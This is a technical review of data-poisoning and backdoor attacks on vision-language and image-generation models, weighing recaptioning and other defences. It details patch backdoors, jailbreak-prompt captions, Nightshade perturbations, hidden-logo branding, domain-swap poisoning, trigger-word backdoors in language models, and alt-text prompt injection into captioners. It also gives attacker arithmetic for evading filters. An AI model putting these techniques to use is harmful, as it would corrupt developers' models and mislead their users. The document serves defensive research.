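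With 92 poisoned images among 9,198, the attack succeeded on 83.5% of harmful requests, as judged by ChatGPT. With one poisoned image, it succeeded on 60%. The rate depended heavily on the jailbreak prompt. With a second prompt, the attack succeeded on 28.1% of requests using 92 poisoned images and on none using one. A model trained on the clean data complied with 8.8% of harmful requests.

Tao and colleagues also found that 78% of their poisoned pairs would pass a standard CLIP filter for matching image and text when they appended the original description to the jailbreak prompt. When they trained on captions in that form, the success rate for the stronger prompt fell from 83.5% to 17.1%, so the version that gets past the filter is a much weaker attack.

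An uncompromised captioner would overwrite jailbreak prompts along with every other caption. But this protects only against changes made before the captioner runs. The captions that Tao and colleagues replaced with jailbreak prompts were already synthetic, written by GPT-4V. In their scenario, an attacker uploads poisoned pairs to a shared dataset, and a developer who downloads such a dataset may assume a captioner wrote its captions. To be sure of the protection, a developer has to run the captioner themselves or be able to check that nobody has edited the captions since it ran.

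### What researchers have measured

Wu and colleagues state the central claim that mismatched-caption attacks fail because the VLM replaces the false caption with a correct one. They support it with reasoning and a diagram of the pipeline. No published experiment appears to measure the success of such an attack before and after full recaptioning.

Wu and colleagues measured the attack without recaptioning. They updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 12,500 image-caption pairs, a quarter of which were poisons, 125 for each of 25 concepts. They counted the attack as successful when a CLIP classifier did not assign a generated picture to the concept in the prompt. The success rate ranged from 83% to 92% across two image collections and three sets of captions, compared with about 9% for a clean model. The same attack reached 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX. If the captioner described all the planted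 pictures correctly, the success rate should drop to about the clean model's 9%, but this is a prediction.

The missing experiment would take little computing time. At the rate Chandrasegaran and colleagues reported, captioning the 3 million images that Carlini and Terzis used would take about 45 hours on one H100 processor. Yang and colleagues put the training time for Carlini and Terzis's 32 models at 3,200 processor hours, or 100 hours per model. Researchers may have thought a test unnecessary because the logic is so simple. A test would still be worth running because it could reveal that the captioning model regularly misreads a patch, which the argument assumes does not happen.

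### Re-pairing images with existing captions

The most similar methods to recaptioning that have been tested also remove the attacker's caption from the image, but replace it with another caption from the same dataset. One of them, RoCLIP, by Yang and colleagues, keeps a changing pool of captions equal in number to 2% of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the nearest caption in the pool, as measured in the model's own vector space. In the other two passes, it trains on the original pairs, including the poisoned ones. The method relies on the model learning clean pairs faster than poisoned ones. Thousands of clean examples quickly bring dog images and dog captions together in the vector space. A deer image with a truck caption doesn't have thousands of similar pairs to reinforce it, so early in training its nearest caption is rarely about trucks.

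In a test on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, replacing every caption with a synthetic one reduced the number of images for which targeted poisoning succeeded from 15 of 16 to two. It also cut the success rate of a patch backdoor planted with 150 images from 78% to zero.

Both defended models also trained on randomly altered data, with cropped, blurred or recoloured images and reworded captions. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller test on 100,000 pairs:

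| Defence | Targeted poisoning | Patch backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 42.3% |
| Random alterations only | 12.5% | 0.33% |
| Re-pairing only | 0% | 0.67% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Random alterations were enough to stop the patch, so the drop from 78% to zero in the larger test is weak evidence for re-pairing. The row for re-pairing alone is more useful because it is the closest to a direct test of the idea behind recaptioning, that these attacks fail once the image is no longer paired with the false caption. The idea held for both attacks in that row.

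Later researchers had less success with RoCLIP. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* reran it and also introduced a finer way to match captions. RoCLIP compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. The newer method, OTCCLIP, compares parts of the image with individual words. It finds the cheapest way to match the two sets,

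cost = minimum over T of Σ Tᵤᵥ × (1 − similarity of image part u and word v)

where Tᵤᵥ is how much of part u the method assigns to word v. (The full formula has an extra term that speeds up the calculation.) The image then receives the caption with the lowest total cost from a pool of 10,000. In principle this can expose a false caption that suits the scene in general but names an object that isn't there.

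| Test on a million pairs | Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 12.5% | – |
| Same | Patch backdoor | 78% | 0% | – |
| OTCCLIP paper | Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 56.25% | 0% |
| Same | Patch backdoor | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% |
| Yao and colleagues | Targeted poisoning | 95.83% | 70.83% | – |
| Same | Trigger word "zx" | 92.66% | 48.21% | – |
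| Same | Trigger sentence | 98.68% | 91.15% | – |

In the last two rows, success means that a search query with the trigger returned a boat first. The attacks differed in strength; for example, the OTCCLIP tests used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, while Yang and colleagues patched 150 images in a million. Even so, RoCLIP's results get steadily worse as the attacks improve, and RoCLIP barely affected the trigger sentence.

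Two features of re-pairing may explain this, and full recaptioning has neither. Re-pairing leaves the attacker's captions in the dataset, so the model can still train on them in passes that use the original pairs or when they are drawn from the pool. It also uses the model being poisoned to choose captions, so a strong early attack can corrupt those choices. A captioner trained beforehand on other data avoids this problem. These are reasons to expect recaptioning to do better against false captions, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

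Re-pairing can also reduce accuracy, because the nearest caption in a pool is often only roughly right. RoCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%. Both figures are low because a million pairs is very little data for CLIP. When Yang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the model's image vectors, RoCLIP raised accuracy from 22.2% to 24.1%, so the damage was mainly to the link between images and words.

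OTCCLIP's reported zero-shot accuracy averaged 13.1% over ten benchmarks, against 10.4% for the undefended model. That comparison is doubtful because the OTCCLIP model was trained for 32 passes through the data, while the undefended model's figures match those Yang and colleagues had published for models trained for 24. The finer matching also takes extra computation, which a developer has to repeat in every training run, whereas they can reuse a captioner's output for any number of models.

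## What survives when recaptioning is partial or mistimed

Full replacement works because no alt-text reaches the training captions. Many developers leave some in, so an attacker's text can still get through. Timing also matters, because a developer may use the alt-text to choose which images to keep before discarding it, or may caption an image that someone later replaces.

### What generated captions lose

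Alt-text often contains facts that a picture does not show. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) includes a random sample of web images with their alt-text and captions from several models. The alt-text for a photograph of a used Mercedes gives the model (C240), the year (2003) and the price ($6,199). The caption from BLIP2, a successor to the BLIP captioner, was "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", with the wrong year and no price. For a house whose alt-text was a street address, BLIP2's caption gave a different, invented address. Some alt-text in the sample was uninformative, however, such as "image8.JPG" for a picture of children in a gym.

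Generated captions also vary less than alt-text. Nguyen and colleagues found that a typical BLIP2 caption was longer than the alt-text and mentioned more visible things, but large samples of BLIP2 captions contained fewer distinct three-word sequences, and the gap seemed to widen as the samples grew. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on human-written captions cut the number of distinct sequences in a million captions from 2.72 million to 1.97 million. CLIP models trained on the fine-tuned captioner's output classified 22.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 28.1% for those trained on the original captioner's output.

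### What mixing gains

To get the benefits of both kinds of text, Nguyen and colleagues scored each image against its alt-text with a public CLIP model and kept the alt-text for the best-matching 30%. They gave the other images BLIP2 captions and dropped any pair that still scored below the same threshold. About 46% of the remaining captions were alt-text, so q was about 0.46. They tested this on pools of 128 million and 1.28 billion web pairs:

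| Training captions | ImageNet, 128M pool | ImageNet, 1.28B pool | Average of 38 tasks, 1.28B pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text, all images | 17.6% | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| Alt-text, best-matching 30% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 52.9% |
| BLIP2, all images | 28.1% | 48.7% | 50.5% |
| BLIP2, best-matching 50% | 30.2% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Mixture | 31.7% | 59.8% | 55.1% |

Dropping alt-text entirely lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points compared with the mixture in the smaller pool, and by 7.2 points in the larger one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety in generated text matters more as the data grows. Their best ImageNet result, 64.3%, came from a mixture whose images were also selected to resemble those in ImageNet. About 63% of its captions were alt-text.

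For image search, however, BLIP2 captions alone worked better than the mixture. With the 128-million pool, models trained only on BLIP2 captions averaged 41.7% on two retrieval benchmarks, compared with 38.0% for the mixture and 13.2% for unfiltered alt-text. A developer who wants a CLIP model only for search therefore has less reason to keep alt-text.

These captioners are old, but newer work still keeps alt-text. In 2024, Li and colleagues used a stronger captioner but kept 80% alt-text in most of their CLIP experiments. *CLIPS* (2024) uses only part of each generated caption when matching text to images, because dropping some of it improved the results. It also trains the model to predict the full generated caption from the image and the alt-text together, so alt-text remains a training input. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy and retrieval without planting any poisons, so their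 scores show how much performance is lost by removing alt-text but not the risk of keeping it.

### The retained share

Suppose a developer decides once for each image, at random, whether to keep its alt-text. If an attacker plants m mismatched-caption poisons, about m × q of them keep the false caption. With 300 poisons and q = 0.2, about 60 survive, and chance would usually keep the number between 46 and 74. To get 300 false captions into the training set, the attacker has to plant

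300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500

pairs. At q = 0.8, 375 would be enough. Since publishing pages is cheap, a fivefold increase is a nuisance to the attacker rather than a barrier. Carlini and Terzis needed only three pairs for a 40% success rate in targeted poisoning, and the same calculation raises that to 15.

Li and colleagues instead redrew the choice of caption each time an image came up in training. Over 30 passes through the data with q = 0.2, each poison appears with its false caption about six times. The chance that it never does is 0.8³⁰, about 0.1%, so nearly all 300 poisons have some effect. Both schemes train the model on false captions about 1,800 times, but redrawing spreads these over 300 poisons shown about six times each, instead of 60 shown 30 times each. This gives the attacker more variety in images and wording, which Carlini and Terzis thought useful, but each poisoned image also appears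 about 24 times with an accurate caption.

Those accurate captions weaken the attack, but a count of surviving poisons doesn't include them. In the patch backdoor with "banana" as its target, an attacker who plants 1,500 patched images to get 300 false captions also adds 1,200 patched images with correct captions. Only 20% of patched images then have a caption about bananas, so the patch is a less reliable sign of such a caption. But if one ordinary photograph in 5,000 shows a banana, as in the earlier example, 20% is still a thousand times the normal rate.

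The arithmetic doesn't show which effect is stronger. Carlini and Terzis found that 75 poisons had a weaker effect in a dataset of 3 million pairs than in smaller ones, which suggests that 60 would also be weak there. RoCLIP is roughly comparable to partial recaptioning because it also keeps the original captions for part of the training, and Yao and colleagues' targeted attack mostly succeeded against it. But RoCLIP's substitute captions come from the poisoned dataset, so recaptioning with a similar share of alt-text might do better. To find out, researchers would have to train models on the same poisons at several values of q and measure how often the attack succeeds.

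Nguyen and colleagues selected captions for replacement by their similarity to the image, so poisoned captions may not survive at the same rate as others. A photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball would normally score poorly, and BLIP2 would replace the caption. The retained share among crude poisons could therefore be close to zero, even though it is 46% overall. An attacker can raise that share by testing captions before publishing them, because the scoring model is public and the threshold in the 128-million pool was a similarity of 0.243. Adding a true description to the harmful text can also get it past the filter, as Tao and colleagues found, though this weakens the attack.

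### Captioners that read the alt-text

A developer can write one caption that draws on both the alt-text and the image, instead of choosing between two captions. Several projects already divide the work between a model that processes the image and one that processes text. According to *CLIP with Quality Captions* (2024), *VeCLIP* (2023) wrote captions with the VLM LLaVA and a language model, whereas LaCLIP only rephrased existing captions. CLIP models trained on captions that drew on the image did better at tasks such as finding and outlining objects.

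Alt-text helps the captioner only when it adds something the captioner could not get from the image, and the captioner cannot check that addition against the image. If the owner of the page with the kingbird photograph writes that it shows a basketball, a good captioner can see a bird and ignore the text. But if the owner writes "Cassin's Kingbird", a similar species, the captioner has little reason to reject the name. It would probably copy it, since the developer wanted it to copy names.

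This design should therefore stop crude mismatches and let plausible ones through. An attacker would struggle to get "banana" into the caption of a patched picture of a church, but could more easily swap the names of two similar birds, two politicians or two brands of running shoe. These are inferences, but a simple test would be to exchange the names on a few thousand pictures of similar things and count how often the captioner repeats the wrong name.

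The alt-text could also contain an instruction, such as to describe a banana whatever the picture shows. A VLM receives the alt-text in the same prompt as the developer's instructions, so it may follow both. How often this would happen depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and needs to be measured. A captioner that isn't given the alt-text avoids this risk, but a picture can also have instructions printed in it.

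Developers can get some names without trusting the page's text by using a separate recognition model, as Tencent did for HunyuanImage 3.0. This helps with things the model can identify from the image, but not with the year or price of a used car.

### Rewriting without the image

A language model that rewrites alt-text without seeing the image keeps a false label and improves the wording around it. If the developer asks for several versions of each caption, the model also produces the varied wording that helps an attacker.

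Rewriting is better at removing odd strings of text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this for language models, which train on text alone. They put several kinds of poison into web documents, split each document into paragraphs of at most 225 words, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what poison remained.

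Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. In a third attack, a harmful answer followed a question containing the meaningless trigger "cfnm". The content of the answer survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. An attacker who wanted 250 documents with the trigger intact would have to start with about 3,700 (250 divided by 0.067).

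No models were trained on the paraphrased documents, so these figures describe the text and not its effect on a model. In a separate experiment without paraphrasing, planted claims made up 0.001% of the training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. That model favoured the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean conversations removed most of this effect, leaving the rate at 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model.

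Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, did train models on rewritten data. They fine-tuned four language models on sets of 800 examples, half of which contained a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They tried five backdoors, with triggers such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024", and counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse a request containing the trigger. Before fine-tuning, another language model rewrote every example. In the simplest version, it only paraphrased. In another, they told it that an attacker had tampered with the text and instructed it to remove any malicious intent. In the strongest version, they also gave it the three most similar examples from a collection of harmless text.

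Halloran and Bhatt also tested poisons without a trigger. They mixed 2% harmful examples into a set of 5,000 and measured how often the fine-tuned model complied with 323 harmful requests.

| Rewriting method | Backdoors, average of four models | No trigger, Llama-3.2-1B | No trigger, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 57.2% | 72.0% |
| Paraphrase | 41.0% | 57.5% | 73.3% |
| Safety instructions | 40.2% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
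| Safety instructions and harmless examples | 30.7% | 25.9% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing nearly halved the success of the backdoors but did not help these two models when there was no trigger. It helped two Qwen models somewhat, though both still complied with more than half of the requests. This agrees with Graf and colleagues, who examined the text itself and found that paraphrasing destroys unusual strings but mostly keeps the meaning.

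Halloran and Bhatt offer a proof that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. It treats the rewriter as if it first judges whether a text is benign, and applies Bayes' rule:

odds of benign with examples = odds of benign without examples × p(examples | benign) ÷ p(examples | malicious)

The proof assumes the final ratio is greater than one because the examples come from a harmless collection, but it does not establish how much greater. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method is useful, although even the best version left almost a third of the backdoor attacks working.

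The method may also transfer poorly to captions. A model that reads only the text can tell that a request for help with a crime is harmful, but a false caption such as "A ripe banana on a plate" looks harmless, and the most similar harmless examples would probably be other captions about bananas. Rewriting without the image should therefore remove a nonsense trigger such as "zx" from most captions but leave false labels in place, because the model has to see the picture to correct them. A trigger written as an ordinary sentence, like the one Yao and colleagues planted, would probably survive more often than "zx".

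### Alt-text that decides which images stay

If a developer filters on alt-text before replacing it, the training set is

D* = {(xᵢ, g(xᵢ)) : score(xᵢ, tᵢ) ≥ θ}

where θ is the lowest acceptable match between image and alt-text.

An attacker whose poison is in the image can write accurate alt-text that closely matches the image to get it through the filter. DataComp-1B contains about one in ten of the pairs in its original pool. If all of an attacker's images passed, their share of the dataset would be about ten times their share of the pool.

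Developers can close this gap by filtering on the image alone, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues did for GPIC, or by captioning first and scoring the new caption. Nguyen and colleagues compared scoring by the new caption with scoring by the alt-text in the 128-million pool, training on BLIP2 captions in both cases. When they kept half the images, selecting by the new caption gave 30.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.6% for the alt-text. When they kept only a tenth, the alt-text did better, with 19.2% compared with 14.6% for the new caption. Captioning before filtering, the safer order, therefore doesn't lower accuracy when the filter is loose but may lower it a lot when the filter is strict.

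Captioning every image before filtering also takes more computing. Nguyen and colleagues used about 4,740 hours on Nvidia A100 processors to caption 1.28 billion images, and 725 hours to score them with CLIP. A developer who first discarded 70% of the images would need only about 1,400 hours to caption the rest. Filtering first is a sensible way to save computing time if nobody is attacking the dataset.

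### Images swapped after captioning

When a dataset consists of links and captions, the new caption describes the image the captioner saw, which may differ from the one a user later downloads. If an attacker gains control of a link in between and replaces the image, the pair (x, g(x)) becomes (x′, g(x)), a mismatched-caption poison. Recaptioning may even make the attacker's search easier, because the attacker needs captions that already contain the target, and generated captions tend to name visible objects plainly.

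Carlini and colleagues found that in 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. The researchers' own swap attack on CLIP used only 1,000 images. New datasets have the same problem. COYO-700M, another list of image links, took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

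To see whether anyone still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for domains that had new owners and served altered images, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

Carlini and colleagues' remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. The curator publishes the hash of each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. The curators of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published image hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most widely used download tool.

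Hashes stop the swap completely, but they also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Requiring an exact match would have discarded 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until it produces the expected hash.

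The curator of a recaptioned dataset has to hash the same files that the captioner received. If the curator hashed the images during the original crawl and downloaded them again for captioning, an attacker could have swapped them in between, and the captions would describe images that don't match the hashes. Chandrasegaran and colleagues avoided this problem by distributing the images themselves. Where copyright or storage costs rule that out, a user can download the images first and run the captioner on their own copies. The new captions then describe the files the user downloaded, including any poisoned images, so the protection again depends on the captioner describing those images correctly.

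## Poisoned images that keep an accurate caption

An attack can survive recaptioning even if the captioner describes every image correctly. When an attacker adds the small checkerboard to 300 photographs of real bananas, the original captions are already accurate, and nearly every patched image still has a caption about bananas after recaptioning.

### A patch on pictures of the target

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, compared poisoned images that had false captions with ones that had accurate captions. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. For one model, they added a patch to 1,500 random images and gave them captions about bananas. For another, they added the patch to 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas and left the text alone. The first model labelled 99.94% of patched test images as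 bananas, and the second 83.58%. With false captions, 75 patched images, a twentieth as many, were enough for 95.26%.

The same pattern appears in ordinary image classifiers. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), attacks that leave the labels correct generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often.

This is probably because the patch adds little that the model couldn't learn from the rest of the picture. When the captions are false, the patch is the only clue to the word "banana", but when the pictures show bananas, the model can predict the word from the fruit. The attack presumably works at all because the patch is still an easy clue. Its pixels are identical every time, while bananas vary in shape, colour and background. How much a model relies on the patch seems to depend on its design, which would fit the 19% success rate that Huang and colleagues found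 with a vision transformer.

Both groups used web captions that happened to fit the images. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack with captions from a VLM, so it is an inference that the attack would survive recaptioning, though a safe one if the captioner recognises bananas. Recaptioning might even strengthen the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that false captions written from a template give the model one strong keyword to learn, while unchanged web captions are more diverse. Generated captions name visible objects plainly and vary less than alt-text, so they may give the model more consistent wording to associate with the patch.

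Full replacement does limit the attacker to targets that they can photograph and the captioner will name. The captioner that called a western kingbird "a small, gray and yellow bird" would let an attacker tie the patch to "bird" but not to the species. The attacker also can't plant a false claim about a person or company that no picture can show, unless they can get words into the caption some other way.

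It is less clear how many images the attack would need in a much larger dataset. The 1,500 poisons were 0.05% of the data, and the same share of a billion images would be 500,000. If the number of poisons matters more than their share, as Carlini and Terzis found for false captions, a few thousand might be enough. But a larger dataset also has more clean pictures of bananas, which could teach the model to recognise the fruit so well that it learns almost nothing from the patch.

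### Defences against the patch

Bansal and colleagues also tested several defences on the two attacks. One adds a second term to the training loss:

L = λ₁ × (usual CLIP loss) + λ₂ × (loss within images and within texts)

The second term rewards the model for giving similar vectors to an image and an altered copy of it, and to a caption and a reworded copy. It never compares images with texts. The combined loss was used either during training on the poisoned data or during later fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs.

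| Defence | Patch with false captions | Patch with accurate captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 83.58% |
| Combined loss during training | 90.72% | 0.01% |
| Finding suspected poisons and unlearning them | 99.89% | 88.20% |
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs, usual loss | 99.8% | 70.12% |
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs, combined loss | 10.46% | 11.08% |

The second row is the most useful for a developer who recaptions. The combined loss barely weakened the attack with false captions but almost eliminated the one with accurate captions, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point (from 19.33% to 18.47%). This fits the idea that the model readily stops relying on the patch when it can use the fruit instead. Recaptioning should remove the false captions, so the two measures together might stop both attacks. That combination is untested, and the result in the table comes from one kind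 of patch and one target.

The third row shows that a filter can detect little from the fit between image and text. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method in that row, flags pairs that the model learns unusually easily. It flagged 65% of the patched images with false captions but only three of the 1,500 with accurate ones.

Huang and colleagues had more success by examining the images' vectors. They trained a CLIP model on the suspect data, drew random batches and looked for images whose vectors were unusually far from their neighbours. At low poisoning rates, a batch of about a thousand contains very few poisoned images, so each one's vector tends to be far from the others in the batch. With a ResNet-50 encoder, a patched image with an accurate caption looked more isolated than a clean image in 97% of comparisons. With a vision transformer, the figure was about 71%, not far above the 50% expected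 from random guessing. They therefore suggest using a ResNet-50 to find the poisoned images, then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

Even if a typical poison is more isolated than 97% of clean images, a filter strict enough to remove it would also discard about 69,000 clean images from the set of 2.3 million pairs. This loss was acceptable because removing the most isolated 10% of the data did not significantly reduce accuracy. Some of the removed images were useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available.

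### Nightshade

A patch changes only part of the picture and has to appear in the model's input at test time. Nightshade, the optimised attack by Shan and colleagues, instead changes the whole picture very slightly to corrupt what an image generator draws for an ordinary word. For example, a poisoned image can still look like a dog to a person and have a caption that mentions a dog, even though the generator processes it as having the features of a cat.

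This is possible because many generators don't train on pixels directly. An encoder first compresses each image into a much smaller set of numbers, and the generator learns to produce those numbers from a caption. The attacker takes a photograph x of a dog and a picture a of a cat, and looks for a small change δ to the photograph that solves

minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(a)), with the visible change kept below a limit p

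where F is the encoder. The altered photograph looks like x but has nearly the same code as a. After enough of these pairs, the generator associates "dog" with codes for cats and draws cats when asked for dogs.

Optimisation also reduces the number of poisoned images the attack needs. In the simple attack with false alt-text, ordinary pictures of cats differ in pose, background and lighting, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. Nightshade's images all push the model in the same direction. Shan and colleagues report that 50 of them had a high probability of making Stable Diffusion XL draw cows for the prompt "car", whereas the simple attack took 750 to 1,000 pairs to reach its highest success rates.

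The consistency of the poisoned images may make the attack easier to notice. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that a generator poisoned this way kept drawing the attacker's particular cat. Asked for a dog playing in a pool, it produced that cat and no pool. Aiming the poisons at many different cat pictures either stopped the attack from working or badly damaged image quality. A user would quickly notice the repeated cat or the damaged images, although an attacker who only wants to make the generator fail on a particular word may not mind.

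### Recaptioning Nightshade images

Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning directly against Nightshade, which few researchers have done for any attack. They discarded all the original captions, used BLIP to caption every training image, poisoned and clean, and trained on the result. Attack success fell by less than 6% on both generators they tested.

BLIP usually still described the poisoned dog image as a dog. It has its own image encoder, and Wu and colleagues write that the shift in visual features, which was computed against the generator's encoder, does not transfer to the VLM. The recaptioned pair was therefore almost the same as the attacker's original, with the word "dog" attached to an image that the generator's encoder represents as a cat.

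A captioner that made the same mistake as the generator might provide better protection than an accurate one, because the attack depends on the two models interpreting the image differently. If both used the same encoder and the captioner wrote "cat", the caption would match the code, and the generator would learn something true about cats. This prediction follows from the mechanism but has not been tested.

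The experiment used models that are now old, with BLIP dating from 2022 and the generators from 2022 and 2023. A modern captioner would probably recognise the dog more reliably, but that is no reason to expect a better defence. Longer captions could change the outcome in either direction. If the caption also mentions wet sand and a red collar, the generator might link the cat's features partly to those words and less strongly to "dog", or the features might corrupt what it learns about several words at once.

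Newer generators may be harder to attack for a reason unrelated to captions. The attacker needs to know how the generator encodes images, and Wu and colleagues expect poisons computed for one model to have little effect on others. If so, a developer who trains a private encoder would be in much less danger than one who reuses a public encoder. But in the only measured result for recaptioning, the attack remained almost intact.

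### Removing the perturbation

Because the harm is in the pixels, developers can check the pixels for it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that detects Nightshade images and removes the perturbation, the pattern of small changes to the pixels. In the paper's tests, the tool recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

Nightshade's popularity made it easier to train a detector. Artists use it to deter developers from training on their work without permission, often with Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style. When the University of Cambridge announced LightShed in June 2025, the two tools had been downloaded almost nine million times in total. Anyone can run them on ordinary pictures to produce as many pairs of altered and unaltered images as the training requires.

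The working of the tool is described step by step in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). LightShed converts an image into a representation that suppresses the subject of the picture and amplifies the pattern of small changes. From this, it estimates the perturbation δ̂ and computes a score for how likely the image is to be poisoned. It then subtracts the estimate:

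x_clean = x − δ̂

If the estimate is good, the dog's code becomes a dog's code again, and any accurate caption, old or new, does no harm.

At the reported detection rate, an attacker who wanted 50 Nightshade images to get past LightShed would have to plant about 250,000. But that rate applies to perturbations from tools that Foerster and colleagues could study. They report that one model generalises across several such techniques, but an attacker with an unpublished method would leave the detector no examples to train on, and could test new images against LightShed before publishing them. The results also don't establish how a detector would perform in a pipeline with billions of compressed and resized web images.

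### Logos that nobody mentions

Jang and colleagues blend a visible company logo into ordinary pictures, such as on a backpack or the back of a chair, and leave the captions unchanged. A generator trained on these pictures then draws the logo even when users don't ask for it. The attack requires no special knowledge of the generator.

Researchers first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never described it. The model then added the toy to its pictures for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". Because no word in the captions referred to the toy, the model had apparently learned that pictures in general contain it.

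To do this with logos, Jang and colleagues first trained an image generator to draw the logo. They used it to edit each picture lightly several times until the logo appeared somewhere it looked natural, then redrew only that area of the original. They used a detector to confirm that the logo was recognisable. People who reviewed the results mixed with untouched pictures rarely noticed the editing, and GPT-4o, a commercial VLM from OpenAI, rarely detected it when given the pictures one at a time. The average CLIP score for the fit between image and caption barely changed.

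They then fine-tuned the generator on 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and used it to generate 100 pictures from new prompts. They measured success as the share of these 100 pictures in which the detector found the logo. The table also includes two versions of the attack that use a trigger.

| Poisoning ratio | No trigger | "4K, high quality" added to poisoned captions | Logo only on backpacks |
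|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

The poisoning ratios used without a trigger are very high. With 25% of the training images poisoned, only about one generated picture in ten had the logo, while the patch attacks on CLIP worked with hundreds of times less poison. In a dataset the size of GPIC, 25% would be about 25 million images, too many for an outsider to plant unnoticed. The attack suits the situation Jang and colleagues describe, in which someone uploads a complete, attractive dataset to a sharing site and other people fine-tune on it. A second test used a dataset of only 78 tarot cards, all with the logo, which then appeared in 39.7% of the generated pictures.

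Recaptioning such a dataset would leave every logo in place. The logos can also spread without further effort by the attacker, because pictures from a poisoned generator may end up in another model's training data. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on such pictures, and it drew the logo too. Their figures suggest that the effect would fade. If 45% of one model's pictures have the logo, the next model trained on them should draw it in roughly a quarter of its pictures, and the model after that in about a tenth.

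### Aiming the logo with a phrase or an object

With a trigger, the attack needs far fewer images. When 5% of the images were poisoned, or about 150 in a set of 3,000, the logo appeared in nearly half of the generated pictures whichever trigger Jang and colleagues used. Both triggers work by concentrating the logo in a small part of the training data, the same concept sparsity that lets a small number of poisoned images corrupt a word like "dog". But one trigger is in the text and the other is in the picture, so recaptioning should affect them very differently.

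The phrase "4K, high quality" appeared only in the captions of poisoned pictures, so the generator learned to draw the logo when a prompt contained those words. Replacing every caption would remove the phrase and leave 5% of the pictures with an undescribed logo. This would be equivalent to the attack without a trigger, at a fifth of the lowest ratio in the table, so the success rate should fall from 45.5% to well below 10%. Some captioners write phrases about picture quality, especially when developers ask them to imitate users' prompts, but they would presumably do so for clean and poisoned pictures alike, so the phrase would no longer distinguish the pictures that contain the logo.

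For the other trigger, the attacker adds the logo only to pictures of backpacks. The captioner still writes "backpack" for these pictures, so the word stays paired with the logo. In a small curated set whose captions already fit the pictures, the success rate should remain near 48.5%. In web data, recaptioning could weaken the attack somewhat, because many clean photographs show backpacks but don't have the word in their alt-text. Adding it would give the generator more examples of backpacks without the logo. Jang and colleagues did not recaption either version, so all of these outcomes are predictions.

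### If the caption names the logo

Recaptioning could interfere with the logo itself only if the new captions mention it. Jang and colleagues kept captions that described the pictures before editing, so no caption could have mentioned the logo. A captioner would work from the edited pictures, so it might mention the logo. As with a caption that mentions the checkerboard, wording such as "a grey backpack with a small red star emblem on the pocket" could lead the generator to draw the logo only when a prompt asks for it.

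Two results give some support to the idea that naming an object in captions makes it something a user can request. To teach a generator the logo, the researchers paired pictures of it with captions containing an invented name, and could then generate the logo by using that name in a prompt. In the toy experiment, the captions did not mention the toy, and it appeared without being requested. However, the two results come from different set-ups. A direct test would train two generators on the same poisoned pictures, with the logo named in one set of captions and left out of the other.

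The captioner would also have to notice the logo, but the attacker has placed it so that people and GPT-4o tend to miss it. Short captions would usually omit it. Some prompts, such as three of the four used for GPIC, tell the captioner to ignore text in the picture, which could make it leave a logo made of letters out of the caption. A separate model that looks for brands, like the one in Tencent's pipeline, would help with famous logos but probably not with new ones.

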